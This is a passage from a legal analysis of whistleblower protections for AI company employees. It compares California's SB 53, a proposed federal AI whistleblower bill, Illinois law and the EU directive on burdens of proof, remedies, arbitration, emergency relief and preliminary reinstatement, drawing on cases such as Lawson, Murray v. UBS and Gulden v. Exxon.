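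A federal trial judge applied the older test and decided for PPG without a trial, because Lawson could not show that the complaints about his performance were a pretext. Lawson appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the state's highest court which test was correct. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger answered for the court that section 1102.6 governs. Under the older test, a dismissal has one true reason, while section 1102.6 allows for several. An employee with a poor sales record can therefore meet her burden of proof if retaliation also played a part. The court did not decide whether retaliation had played a part in Lawson's case.

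PPG objected that the easier standard would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that an employer can still ask for judgment before trial by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that complaints about the standard itself should go to the Legislature. This only partly answers the objection, because to win before trial an employer needs evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could doubt it would have made the same decision. More cases probably reach trial than under the older test, and that gives employers a reason to settle.

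*Lawson* interpreted section 1102.6, but the Legislature used nearly the same words in SB 53 three years later, so a court would have little reason to read the two provisions differently.

### Does the employer have to mean harm?

Managers sometimes dismiss a whistleblower with no wish to punish her. A manager might honestly believe that an engineer would be happier on a team that did less safety testing, then dismiss her when no such team had room. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers such dismissals.

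Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities reflected his own views. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business. When he told his supervisor, the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite having recently given him a strong performance review. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

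The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It took retaliatory intent to mean something like hostility, and found that the statute does not require it. An employer that treats a worker worse because of her report has broken the law even if it bears her no hostility. An employee can use proof of hostility to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, but she may also use other evidence.

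UBS had argued that employers would then face liability for innocent decisions. The Court answered that an employer can avoid liability by showing that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. It conceded that the rule protects employers less than some alternatives would, and said that Congress had designed it that way. An honest company with poor records would have more trouble proving what it would have done.

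California may require slightly more. In *Lawson*, Kruger wrote that liability under section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent. The two courts probably mean different things by "retaliatory intent", since a company can intend to retaliate, in the sense of acting because of a report, without feeling any hostility. In *Murray*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately that an employee must still show intent in this weaker sense.

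The statutes also differ in wording. Under the federal rule, an employee must show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal, while under section 1107.1(g) she must show that an activity the section forbids, meaning the retaliation, contributed to it. Suppose the engineer's report leads to an audit, the audit finds that she had broken a serious security rule, and the company dismisses her for that. On a generous reading of the federal rule, her report contributed to the dismissal because it led to the audit. In California, the company could answer that nobody held the report against her. Under either rule, it would have a good defense if it could show that it had dismissed other people for the same breach.

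### How much must the report contribute?

Murray's case then returned to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the appeals court disagreed, ruling that a whistleblower's report must cause or help cause the dismissal and that merely influencing it is not enough. UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills.

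The Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025) sets out two complaints that UBS made about the instruction. The first, which is fair, is that the word "tended" could let jurors find against a company because whistleblowing tends to get people fired, without deciding whether it got this person fired. The second is that jurors could rely on a report that affected the decision without helping to cause it. That distinction is harder to apply, because jurors may find it difficult to say how a report could do one without the other.

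Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight federal appeals courts that use the broader definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Court refused on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the definition still depends on where an employee sues. The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, uses the broader definition, and Kruger quoted it in *Lawson* when explaining California's own rule. An engineer in San Francisco is therefore in a better position than one in New York who sues under a federal statute with the same wording.

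### The federal bill's route through the Labor Department

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, uses the complaint procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2000 for airline workers who report safety problems. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the burdens of proof in the same section, so *Murray* is relevant to the AI bill.

Under the aviation procedure, an employee files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration notifies the employer and investigates. It drops the complaint if the employee cannot make an initial case that her report contributed to the retaliation, or if the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Otherwise the department can order relief, even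 before the case ends, and either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If a complaint is frivolous or made in bad faith, the department can order the employee to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

After 180 days without a final decision, a dismissed employee could sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury, unless her own bad faith caused the delay. An investigation followed by a hearing can easily take longer than that, so many employees with the money and patience for a lawsuit could probably get to court.

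Dismissed employees could miss a deadline they didn't know about. The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. The 90-day limit in the aviation law would therefore seem to apply. An engineer who spent four months looking for work before consulting a lawyer could already have lost her claim.

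The deadline for suing is also unclear. The bill bars an action more than six years after the violation "or" more than three years after the employee knew the facts. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the AIWI and CARMA proposal, reads this as allowing whichever date is later, up to a maximum of ten years. The literal words suggest whichever is earlier, but a ten-year maximum would then never matter, which supports the paper's reading.

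A more serious gap is that the AI bill doesn't specify the burden of proof in court. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the aviation law's burdens to an employee's claim, according to the statement of the question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2023). The AI bill mentions those burdens only for complaints to the Labor Department. A judge might well apply them in court, since the lawsuit continues the same dispute. But a company could argue for the ordinary meaning of "because of", the phrase in the bill's ban on retaliation. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that workers who claim retaliation under the main federal job discrimination law must prove that the employer would not have acted without their complaint. On that reading, an engineer with a mixed performance record could win before the Labor Department and lose on the same facts before a jury. Adding a sentence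 to the bill that applies the same burdens in court would prevent this.

### Presumptions in Europe and the rules in Illinois

The EU Whistleblower Directive shifts the burden earlier than either American model. Under Article 21(5), a worker must show that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, but not that the two were connected. The court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". But the directive does not require clear and convincing evidence, so a European employer may need less proof to rebut the presumption than an employer in California would. The presumption also makes less difference than it would in the United States, because most European employers already need a reason to dismiss anyone.

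Gitau and colleagues propose a limited presumption for the federal bill. If an employer acted against someone within 90 days of her report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise. California already has a 90-day presumption for some retaliation claims under its Labor Code, but section 1107.1 has none. The proposed rule would help employees whose only evidence is the timing of their dismissal, but it would also help someone who filed a report because she expected to lose her job.

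LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes Illinois's SB 315 as protecting covered employees but creating no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue under the AI act itself. Employees can sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 extends to violations of the AI act. The safest course for a dismissed employee in Chicago is therefore a claim under the Whistleblower Act, although, unlike California's law, it does not require clear and convincing evidence from the employer.

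### What the employee can win

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois Whistleblower Act | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | Damages for the harm proved | Back pay with interest | Twice the back pay, with interest | Full compensation under national law |
| Job back after winning | Possible through a court order | Yes | Yes, with the same seniority | Depends on national law |
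| Legal fees | At the court's discretion | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law |
| Ban on forced arbitration | None | None in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000 in some cases | $10,000 | None | Set by each country |

Section 1107.1 mentions legal fees and injunctions but not damages. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig still tells employers to expect claims for damages. The section leaves an employee's other remedies under state law intact, so her lawyers would normally add a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. That claim can bring compensation for emotional distress and, if the employer behaved badly enough, punitive damages.

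An employee who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months loses $450,000 in salary. In California she could claim that sum as damages. Under the federal bill the employer would owe twice as much, $900,000, plus interest and legal costs.

A new job would reduce both amounts. Courts usually subtract what a dismissed worker earned elsewhere, and the bill doubles only the back pay "otherwise owed". If she started a job paying $200,000 a year six months into the period, she would have earned $200,000 by the end of it, reducing her loss to $250,000 and the doubled award to $500,000.

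Shares complicate the calculation because staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose the same employee, still without a new job, would also have received shares worth $500,000 a year. She would have lost $750,000 in shares over the 18 months. The federal bill does not expressly mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as unsettled. If a court counted the shares as back pay, she would receive $2.4 million before interest. If it treated them as ordinary damages, without doubling, she would receive $1.65 million, and if it left them out, $900,000. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity expressly because the uncertainty matters most to senior employees.

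In California, a dismissed employee could claim lost shares as part of her damages, but she would have to prove their value, which is difficult when a company's shares do not trade publicly. The federal bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which would give a former employee an argument against threats to vested equity like the one Daniel Kokotajlo faced.

Legal costs can exceed the jury's award. In Murray's case, the jury awarded $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, according to the law firm Miller Nash. His fees and costs came to $1,769,287.52, almost twice the award. Few employees could pay such a bill, so a lawyer who might go unpaid will look closely at the rules on fees. The federal bill would require the employer to pay a winning employee's fees, while SB 53 only allows a court to order this.

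Reinstatement is harder to value. After 18 months the engineer's project may have ended, and the models she tested may be out of date. Her former managers may not want to give her access to new ones. American courts sometimes award future lost pay instead when it has become impractical for the employee and employer to work together.

### Forced arbitration

Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator will decide any dispute. An arbitrator would normally apply the same burdens of proof, but there is no jury, the hearing is usually private and the losing side has very limited rights of appeal. In a safety case, a private hearing can also keep evidence from regulators and other staff who might have learned of it through a public trial.

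SB 53 does not ban mandatory arbitration agreements, and a state ban might not have survived. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California law that stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. Congress can make exceptions to that Act, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley claims in 2010. The AI bill contains a similar exception, under which employees could not waive the bill's rights by contract, including through an agreement that requires arbitration before they seek relief.

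### Penalties for the company

California's general whistleblower law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which has gone to the employee since 2024. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, these maximums are 0.002 percent and 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company could therefore face a penalty 100 times larger for publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk than for dismissing the employee who reported it.

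Even the $10,000 penalty is not certain in every case. It comes from section 1102.5, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own. A covered employee who reported only a danger that broke no law might therefore not receive it. FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that the Illinois AI act sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for a repeat, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

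The federal bill contains no civil penalty, so a company would pay only what it owed the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want criminal penalties, and cite California's Labor Code as a precedent.

LawAI argues that a $10,000 fine will not deter a large developer but that a lawsuit might. The figures above partly support the claim about lawsuits. Damages, doubled pay and both sides' legal fees can total several million dollars, which a department manager would notice even if the company's investors did not. But the company pays only if the employee sues and then wins or settles. An employee who quickly finds a better-paid job can claim little lost salary, however clear the retaliation was, so a penalty that a regulator could seek would matter most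 in her case.

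## How does emergency relief work under California's AI law?

SB 53 lets a dismissed employee ask a judge to intervene within weeks, before a trial. Subdivision (h) of section 1107.1 allows a temporary order on less proof than courts normally require, and subdivision (i) keeps the order in force while the company appeals.

### Filing the petition

Under SB 53 as enacted, a covered employee can petition for emergency relief only as part of a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding, though she can file the petition on the same day she starts the case. The administrative route probably means a complaint to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who investigates retaliation claims, because SB 53 refers to the commissioner's review procedure. Whistleblower Network News reported in *California Passes Bill With Whistleblower-Friendly Anti-Retaliation Provisions* that legislators had extended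 the deadline for such complaints from six months to a year.

An employee may file for emergency relief in any county where the violation allegedly occurred, or where "the person" lives or does business. SB 53 does not define this person. The wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 306* (2017), where the same phrase refers to whoever allegedly committed the violation, so here it must mean the company. A large developer does business across the state, so its employees have a wide choice of courts.

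A whistleblower seeking emergency relief must serve notice on the company when she files, and the judge cannot grant relief until she has. SB 53 sets no minimum notice period. For urgent requests, California's general court rules normally require notice by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, so the company might have only a day to prepare.

An employee who has only heard that her manager plans to dismiss her may be too early to get emergency relief. The judge needs reasonable cause to believe that a violation "has occurred", so she would have to argue that the threat was itself retaliation. After a dismissal, the company might argue that she is no longer a "covered employee", because SB 53 does not mention former employees. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would deny emergency relief to the people who most obviously need it.

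Employees who have agreed to arbitration can still ask a California court for temporary protection, but it is harder to get because the state's arbitration law allows it only if the arbitrator's eventual award might otherwise be ineffectual. The company would argue that an arbitrator can award lost pay later, and the employee would have to respond that no award can return her to a project that has ended.

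### A lower bar than the ordinary test

Someone who wants a court to intervene before trial must ordinarily show that they will suffer irreparable harm if the court does nothing, that they are likely to win the case, and that the balance of harms favors them (Fisher Phillips, *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law*, 2017).

Dismissed employees who seek emergency relief usually fail to show irreparable harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a probationary employee of a federal agency asked a court to stop her dismissal while she challenged how the agency had handled it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her lost income and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable injury, since she could recover back pay later. Having little savings and trouble finding another job would not normally be enough either, because most people who lose a job face those problems.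 The Court left room for extraordinary cases, and an AI engineer on a skilled-worker visa might argue that hers is one, because she may have only 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. A well-paid citizen with savings would have little chance.

To grant emergency relief under SB 53, a judge must find only that "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". The employee does not have to prove irreparable harm or show that she will probably win.

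"Reasonable cause" also appears earlier in section 1107.1, where it describes the employee's belief that the company is creating a danger or breaking the law. In subdivision (h) it describes the judge's view of whether the company retaliated. The judge has to consider both, because dismissing an employee is a violation only if her report was protected. For the San Francisco engineer who reported a skipped test for biological weapons, the judge would ask whether she had good grounds to think that skipping the test created a catastrophic risk, and then whether she might have been dismissed because of her report.

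SB 53 does not define how strong the evidence for emergency relief must be. If a manager dismissed an employee three weeks after reading her warning and had never criticized her work before, that would probably be enough. The company would answer that it would have dismissed her anyway. Because it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence at trial, a judge could reasonably decide that a merely plausible explanation is not enough to defeat the petition.

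The low standard also makes up for the employee's lack of evidence. She files before discovery, so she has only her own messages, her memory and whatever colleagues will swear to, while the company has the emails in which managers discussed her.

### What the judge can order

The clauses on the judge's discretion are hard to reconcile. One allows the relief that the judge considers "just and proper", but another provides that appropriate relief "shall be issued" once the employee shows reasonable cause. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), written by employers' lawyers about the same words in the 2017 law, concluded that a court must grant relief on that showing. The best reading is that reasonable cause entitles the employee to some order, and the judge decides what a just and proper order would contain. A company could argue instead that reasonable cause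 is only a minimum and that the judge may still refuse, but the word "shall" counts against that reading.

In deciding what is just and proper, the judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, meaning the risk that the dismissal will frighten them into silence. This could matter a great deal in a safety team of a dozen people, who will all have their own beliefs about why their colleague left. The dismissed employee's lawyers might offer sworn statements from colleagues who have stopped raising concerns. Fisher Phillips objected that this factor can only help the employee. That is nearly true, though a company could reduce the factor's weight by showing that other people had reported problems and kept their jobs.

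Subdivision (h) does not mention reinstatement. Luskin, the Princeton researcher, criticized SB 53's remedies as ambiguous and expected lawsuits over what relief was available. But in 2017, both sides understood the same wording to allow a judge to restore a job. *SB306* (2017), by the workplace safety campaign group Worksafe, welcomed the prospect of temporary reinstatement, and Goodwin warned employers that courts could order it.

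A judge might also order a partial return, in which the company puts the engineer back on the payroll and lets her shares keep vesting without having to give her access to unreleased models. This would protect her income and ease the company's security worries, but her colleagues would still see that she could no longer do her old work because she had reported a danger.

The order could cost the company about $67,000 a month, or $1.2 million over 18 months, for the engineer in the earlier example, who earns $300,000 a year in salary and $500,000 in shares. Under California's general rule, a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must require a bond from the person who asked for it, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. SB 53 does not mention a bond, so the general rule seems to apply. The bond should be well below $1.2 million if the engineer is working,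 because the company gets her work in return. Even a modest bond could deter someone who has just lost her salary, though judges can waive it for people who cannot afford one.

### How long the order lasts

A temporary order stays in force until a court or agency makes a "determination" or the Labor Commissioner's review procedure ends, whichever is later, unless the judge sets another end date.

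These terms make most sense for complaints to the Labor Commissioner. Under the 2017 law, the commissioner has up to a year to decide a complaint. If the commissioner issues a citation, the company has 30 days to request a review. A hearing must start within 90 days of that request, and the hearing officer has another 90 days after it ends to issue a decision. These periods total 575 days, or about 19 months, plus the hearing itself. If the commissioner finds no violation, the order may end much sooner.

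The terms are less clear in a lawsuit, because a "judicial determination" could be the final judgment or an earlier ruling in the same case. The earlier ruling seems the better reading, because SB 53 says the court may "thereafter" issue a preliminary or permanent injunction, and a preliminary injunction by definition comes before judgment. The confusion probably arose because legislators wrote the sentence for the commissioner's procedure, in which an agency decides first and a court may act afterwards. A judge can avoid the problem by putting a date in the order.

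An employee who wants protection to continue must show that a preliminary or permanent injunction is "just and proper". At this stage, the court "may" grant one but does not have to. She would be wise to present evidence on every part of the ordinary test for an injunction, including harm that money cannot repair, in case the judge requires it.

### The exception for unrelated conduct

Under a temporary order, the company may still discipline or dismiss the employee "for conduct that is unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". For example, if she harasses a colleague after she returns, the company can dismiss her without first asking the judge to lift the order.

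That exception was not in the draft of the bill that the California Legislature published on 28 June 2017. In July, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, complained that nothing in the bill would let an employer dismiss someone who committed sexual harassment or threatened violence once a court had issued an order. The enacted law included the exception, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2017) lists only one amendment between the June draft and the enacted law, on 8 September. Legislators therefore seem to have added the exception in response to CalChamber's complaint, although the timing alone does not prove this.

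Related conduct is harder to define. If the engineer had copied confidential test results to support her warning, the company might call this an unrelated security breach, while she would call it part of her report. If the company acted on its view and a judge disagreed, the judge could find that it had violated the order or retaliated again. The exception also uses the word "conduct", and it is uncertain whether that includes a layoff, which is not a response to anything the employee did. The exception applies only to temporary orders, so a judge who issued a later injunction would have to write any similar exception into it.

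### Why an appeal does not suspend the order

In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires someone to act, but not one that forbids an action. Kruger explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021) that an appeal should preserve the existing state of affairs. Without the suspension, a landowner ordered to tear down a building could win the appeal after the building was gone. An order not to build leaves things as they are, so it can stay in force during the appeal.

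*Daly* concerned an order to remove a county supervisor and seat a replacement. The California Supreme Court held that the order required action, so the county's appeal automatically suspended it. Kruger discussed a 1983 case in which a court ordered a farm employer to dismiss replacement workers and rehire strikers. The appeal suspended that order too, even though the statute authorizing the order did not mention suspension, because the general rule in section 916 of the Code of Civil Procedure applied by default.

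Without subdivision (i), a company could suspend an engineer's reinstatement by filing an appeal. Subdivision (i) sets section 916 aside and provides that relief under section 1107.1 "shall not be stayed pending appeal". The provision is also good evidence that legislators expected judges to order reinstatement. Orders that only forbid conduct already stay in force during an appeal, so it would have almost no effect if judges could issue only those orders.

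Separate provisions allow trial and appeal courts to suspend an order at their discretion, usually when an appeal raises difficult legal questions and the appellant would otherwise lose the benefit of winning. It is unsettled whether subdivision (i) also removes that power. The company could point out that the clause names only section 916, which governs automatic suspension. The employee could reply that "shall not be stayed" has no exceptions. The employee's reading fits the words better, but appeal judges may be reluctant to accept that they cannot suspend an order they think is clearly wrong.

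### From the 2017 law to SB 53

Senate Bill 306 passed the Assembly 45 to 29 and the Senate 25 to 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB306* (2017). It let the Labor Commissioner seek emergency relief during an investigation, and it added two sections to the Labor Code for employees who sue under California's general whistleblower law. Section 1102.61 lets them petition a court for emergency relief, and section 1102.62 sets the terms. Both sections took effect in January 2018.

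SB 53 repeats the emergency relief terms of the 2017 sections almost word for word. An accountant at an AI company who reports a breach of its safety framework is not a covered employee under SB 53, but she can seek the same relief under the 2017 sections. The main gain for covered employees is that they can also seek this relief after reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The idea of including emergency relief in an AI law predates SB 53. *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, describes an earlier bill, evidently the vetoed SB 1047, that would have let employees petition for temporary or preliminary relief. The California Legislature's draft of SB 53 from 27 February 2025 contained emergency relief and the clause on appeals. Both applied to all employees, a term that then included corporate officers, certain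 contractors and unpaid advisors on critical risks. The draft of 27 March left these clauses unchanged.

In bargaining with industry, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted the late restrictions on who qualified, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The terms of the emergency relief did not change. A company that objected to them might have had little reason to fight them in 2025, because employees could already use nearly identical rules under the general law.

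### Does *Starbucks v. McKinney* matter in California?

The wording may be much older than 2017. Section 10(j) of the National Labor Relations Act, which Congress added in 1947, lets the federal labor board seek temporary orders against employers and unions. Like California's law, it refers to where a person "resides or transacts business" and allows whatever relief the court considers "just and proper". California's clauses follow it so closely that the drafters probably copied it.

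In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* that judges must use the ordinary test when the labor board seeks an order under section 10(j). The board has to show that it is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor one. Starbucks had dismissed several workers in Memphis who were trying to form a union and had invited a television crew into their store after hours, and the board had obtained an order to reinstate them. The lower courts had asked only whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law and whether an order would be just and proper. The Supreme Court reasoned that a law must be clear to displace the ordinary test, and that "just and proper" was too general.

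The ruling interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind a California court interpreting a California one. Its reasoning would not help a developer much either, because California's Legislature wrote the "reasonable cause" test into the statute. That is the kind of clear instruction the Supreme Court found missing from section 10(j), where the test had come from judges.

*Starbucks* could help a developer more against a later injunction than against the first order, because the sentence on later injunctions uses "just and proper" without repeating the reasonable-cause test. The employee could respond that the reasonable-cause clause covers "appropriate injunctive relief" in general, and that the petition clause mentions preliminary as well as temporary relief. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally. She has the better argument, but it is less secure than her position on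 the first order.

*Starbucks* could matter more if the case moved to federal court, where judges often apply their own test for preliminary injunctions even to state-law claims. That test requires irreparable harm. A developer based in another state can often move a Californian's lawsuit to federal court, but one headquartered in California generally cannot if the claim rests only on state law, because a defendant sued in its home state cannot use differences in state citizenship as grounds for the move. Employees of San Francisco's AI companies therefore have a better chance of keeping California's low threshold than people who work in California for a company based in Texas or Washington.

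### From dismissal to order

A lawyer who moved quickly could get an employee before a judge within about two weeks. The timetable below assumes the employee sues in state court.

| Time since dismissal | Step | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | She finds a lawyer and gathers evidence | The lawyer's speed |
| Day 10 | She files the lawsuit and petition, and notifies the company | Section 1107.1(h) |
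| Days 11 to 14 | A judge considers a temporary order | General rules for urgent hearings |
| Week 5 or later | A judge considers a preliminary injunction | 16 court days' notice for an ordinary motion |
| Following months | The company may appeal, but the order remains in force | Section 1107.1(i) |
| Year 2 or 3 | Trial | Fisher Phillips' estimate for retaliation cases |

A crowded court calendar could delay the first hearing, and some judges might refuse a temporary order but grant an early hearing on a preliminary injunction. The Labor Commissioner can also petition a court on an employee's behalf. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *New California Law Raises the Stakes in Labor Commissioner Investigations* (2017) suggested that limited resources could reduce the effect of the commissioner's new powers, so most employees will probably need their own lawyer.

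From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymized report on the warnings received from covered employees. SB 53 does not require figures on lawsuits or emergency orders, so the state may not count petitions for emergency relief.

### The dispute over the low threshold

Supporters of the 2017 law argued that slow remedies do not persuade anyone to speak up. Workers Comp Zone's *Brown Signs Retaliation Bill* quotes a legislative analysis that describes workers waiting a year or more to get a job back. By then the worker may have found another job, and colleagues know only that someone complained and was then gone. According to the same analysis, the state opened investigations into 1,874 retaliation cases in 2014, though not all of those complaints were necessarily justified.

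The argument about delay is stronger for AI companies than for most employers. A developer may release a model within weeks of dismissing the engineer who warned about it. Her colleagues are best placed to notice if the developer skips the next test, but her dismissal may discourage them from reporting it. An order issued a year later would do little about either problem.

Employers objected that the law gives an accuser the benefits of winning before anyone has tested the accusation. CalChamber complained that a worker who alleges retaliation would get an order more easily than a victim of stalking, who must show irreparable harm. It also warned that investigations could take three years despite the 60-day deadline then in force. Fisher Phillips claimed that employees who expect dismissal for poor performance often file complaints to protect themselves. The firm relies on what it describes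 as employers' experience and gives no figures, but the incentive is real because a low threshold makes a weak claim more valuable. Employers also have no reliable way to recover the time that managers spend supervising someone they wanted to dismiss.

A particular weakness is that no one screens the employee's claim before it reaches court. In the federal labor cases, the board had investigated and issued its own complaint before it asked for an order. Under section 1107.1, an employee can go to court alone, with only her own account of events. Judges can reduce the risk this creates by requiring specific evidence that the managers who dismissed her knew of her report.

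SB 53's clause on appeals is easier to defend if it only ends the automatic suspension of orders than if it bans suspension altogether. In *Daly*, Kruger acknowledged that automatic suspension can be unfair to people with strong cases, because an appeal can take a long time. She suggested that the Legislature might let courts weigh each side's chance of success and the harm it would suffer. SB 53 removes the unfairness to the employee, but if it also bars discretionary suspension, a company with a strong appeal would have to keep employing her until the appeal ended. A judge could reduce that burden by setting a fixed end date for the order and reviewing the evidence before renewing it, while still protecting the employee in the first weeks.

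## How have other systems restored a job before trial?

SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, so the best evidence on how reinstatement orders work in practice comes from older laws. Under several US federal laws, a government agency investigates a dismissal and can order the employee reinstated while the employer contests the finding. In Britain, a judge decides within weeks, on documents alone, and an employee who succeeds usually stays at home on full pay. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to offer interim relief but leaves the method to them.

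### The American order that companies could ignore

The aviation-safety procedure, which Sarbanes-Oxley also uses, requires the Labor Department to order preliminary reinstatement if its investigators find reasonable cause to believe a complaint. The employer has 30 days to object, but objecting does not suspend the reinstatement. The aviation law gives the department 60 days to complete the investigation.

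Practice can fall far short of this, as the leading case shows. John Scott Bechtel and Willie Jacques were vice presidents of Competitive Technologies, a Connecticut company that licensed inventions. They said it had fired them in June 2003 for raising concerns about its financial reporting. According to EHS Today's *District Court* (2005), they complained to the Labor Department that September, and the department issued its findings in February 2005, more than 16 months later. It ordered the company to take them back. When the company refused, a district judge ordered it to comply.

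In the Second Circuit's *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies, Inc* (2006), two of the three appeal judges voted to cancel the district judge's order, for different reasons. Judge Dennis Jacobs concluded that courts had no power to enforce a preliminary order, because the aviation law lets them enforce orders issued under its paragraph on final orders, and preliminary orders come under another. He thought Congress might have wanted this, because reasonable cause is a "tentative and inchoate" basis for forcing a company to act, and an employee could repeatedly regain and lose the job as each new decision reversed the last.

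Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the statute, "no matter how it is read, does not make complete sense", and left the question of enforcement open. He voted to cancel the reinstatement order because investigators had not told the company enough about the evidence against it. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Supreme Court had held that the government can order an employer to reinstate a worker without a full hearing, but must first tell the employer the substance of the evidence and let it respond. Judge Chester Straub dissented, arguing that Congress had no reason to keep reinstatement in force during an objection if a company could simply disobey.

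Straub's reading makes better sense of the law's purpose, but Jacobs's fits its words better. The whistleblower law for truck drivers lets federal courts enforce preliminary orders as well as final ones, which shows that Congress knew how to write such a clause.

Although *Bechtel* produced no majority on the question, later courts mostly sided with Jacobs. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2013) describes several of the cases. In one, David Welch, the chief financial officer of a small Virginia bank, won before an administrative law judge after a full hearing, but a federal court refused to enforce his reinstatement while the bank appealed within the department. The department's Administrative Review Board had declined to suspend the order, partly because Welch had already waited more than three and a half years for his pay. The board later ruled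 against him on the merits, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2008, so enforcing the order would have made the bank employ him for years under a decision that was later reversed.

In 2010 a federal judge in Tennessee took Straub's view and ordered a bank to reinstate its former chief financial officer. Six days later the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, suspended the order. It reasoned that money could make up for the officer's losses if he won, but the bank could not undo the disruption of his return if it won. By October he had dropped his complaint and no longer wanted the job.

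The department's judges cannot punish a company that disobeys either. When one of them fined the manufacturer Trane for refusing to reinstate an employee, the review board cancelled the fine, ruling that only federal courts could enforce such orders. Where courts follow Jacobs, therefore, nobody can enforce a preliminary order.

### What happens when the employee goes to court

Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch evaluated oil reserves for Exxon Mobil and objected internally that the company had overvalued production from one oil basin by about $20 billion. Exxon Mobil fired both within three months of a *Wall Street Journal* article on the subject, which cited unnamed current and former employees. They complained to the Labor Department in February 2021 and won a preliminary reinstatement order almost 20 months later, in October 2022. Exxon Mobil refused to obey it.

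A federal judge in New Jersey held that he could not enforce the order. Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, written by employers' lawyers, welcomed the ruling as part of a "growing chorus". Gulden and Burch appealed. Siri Nelson of the National Whistleblower Center, which supported them, told the Whistleblowers Blog that preliminary reinstatement lets whistleblowers keep working while the authorities evaluate their cases. On the other side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Supplemental Coalition Amicus Brief Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024) went further than Jacobs had, arguing that Sarbanes-Oxley does not incorporate the aviation law's power to order preliminary reinstatement.

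The appeal settled neither point. In June 2024, after their case had been before the department for more than 1,150 days, Gulden and Burch used their right to leave the administrative process and sue in federal court. The department then closed its case. The Third Circuit majority in *Lindsey Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024) held that the reinstatement order had ended with the department's case, so there was nothing left to enforce.

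### Would the federal AI bill import the power?

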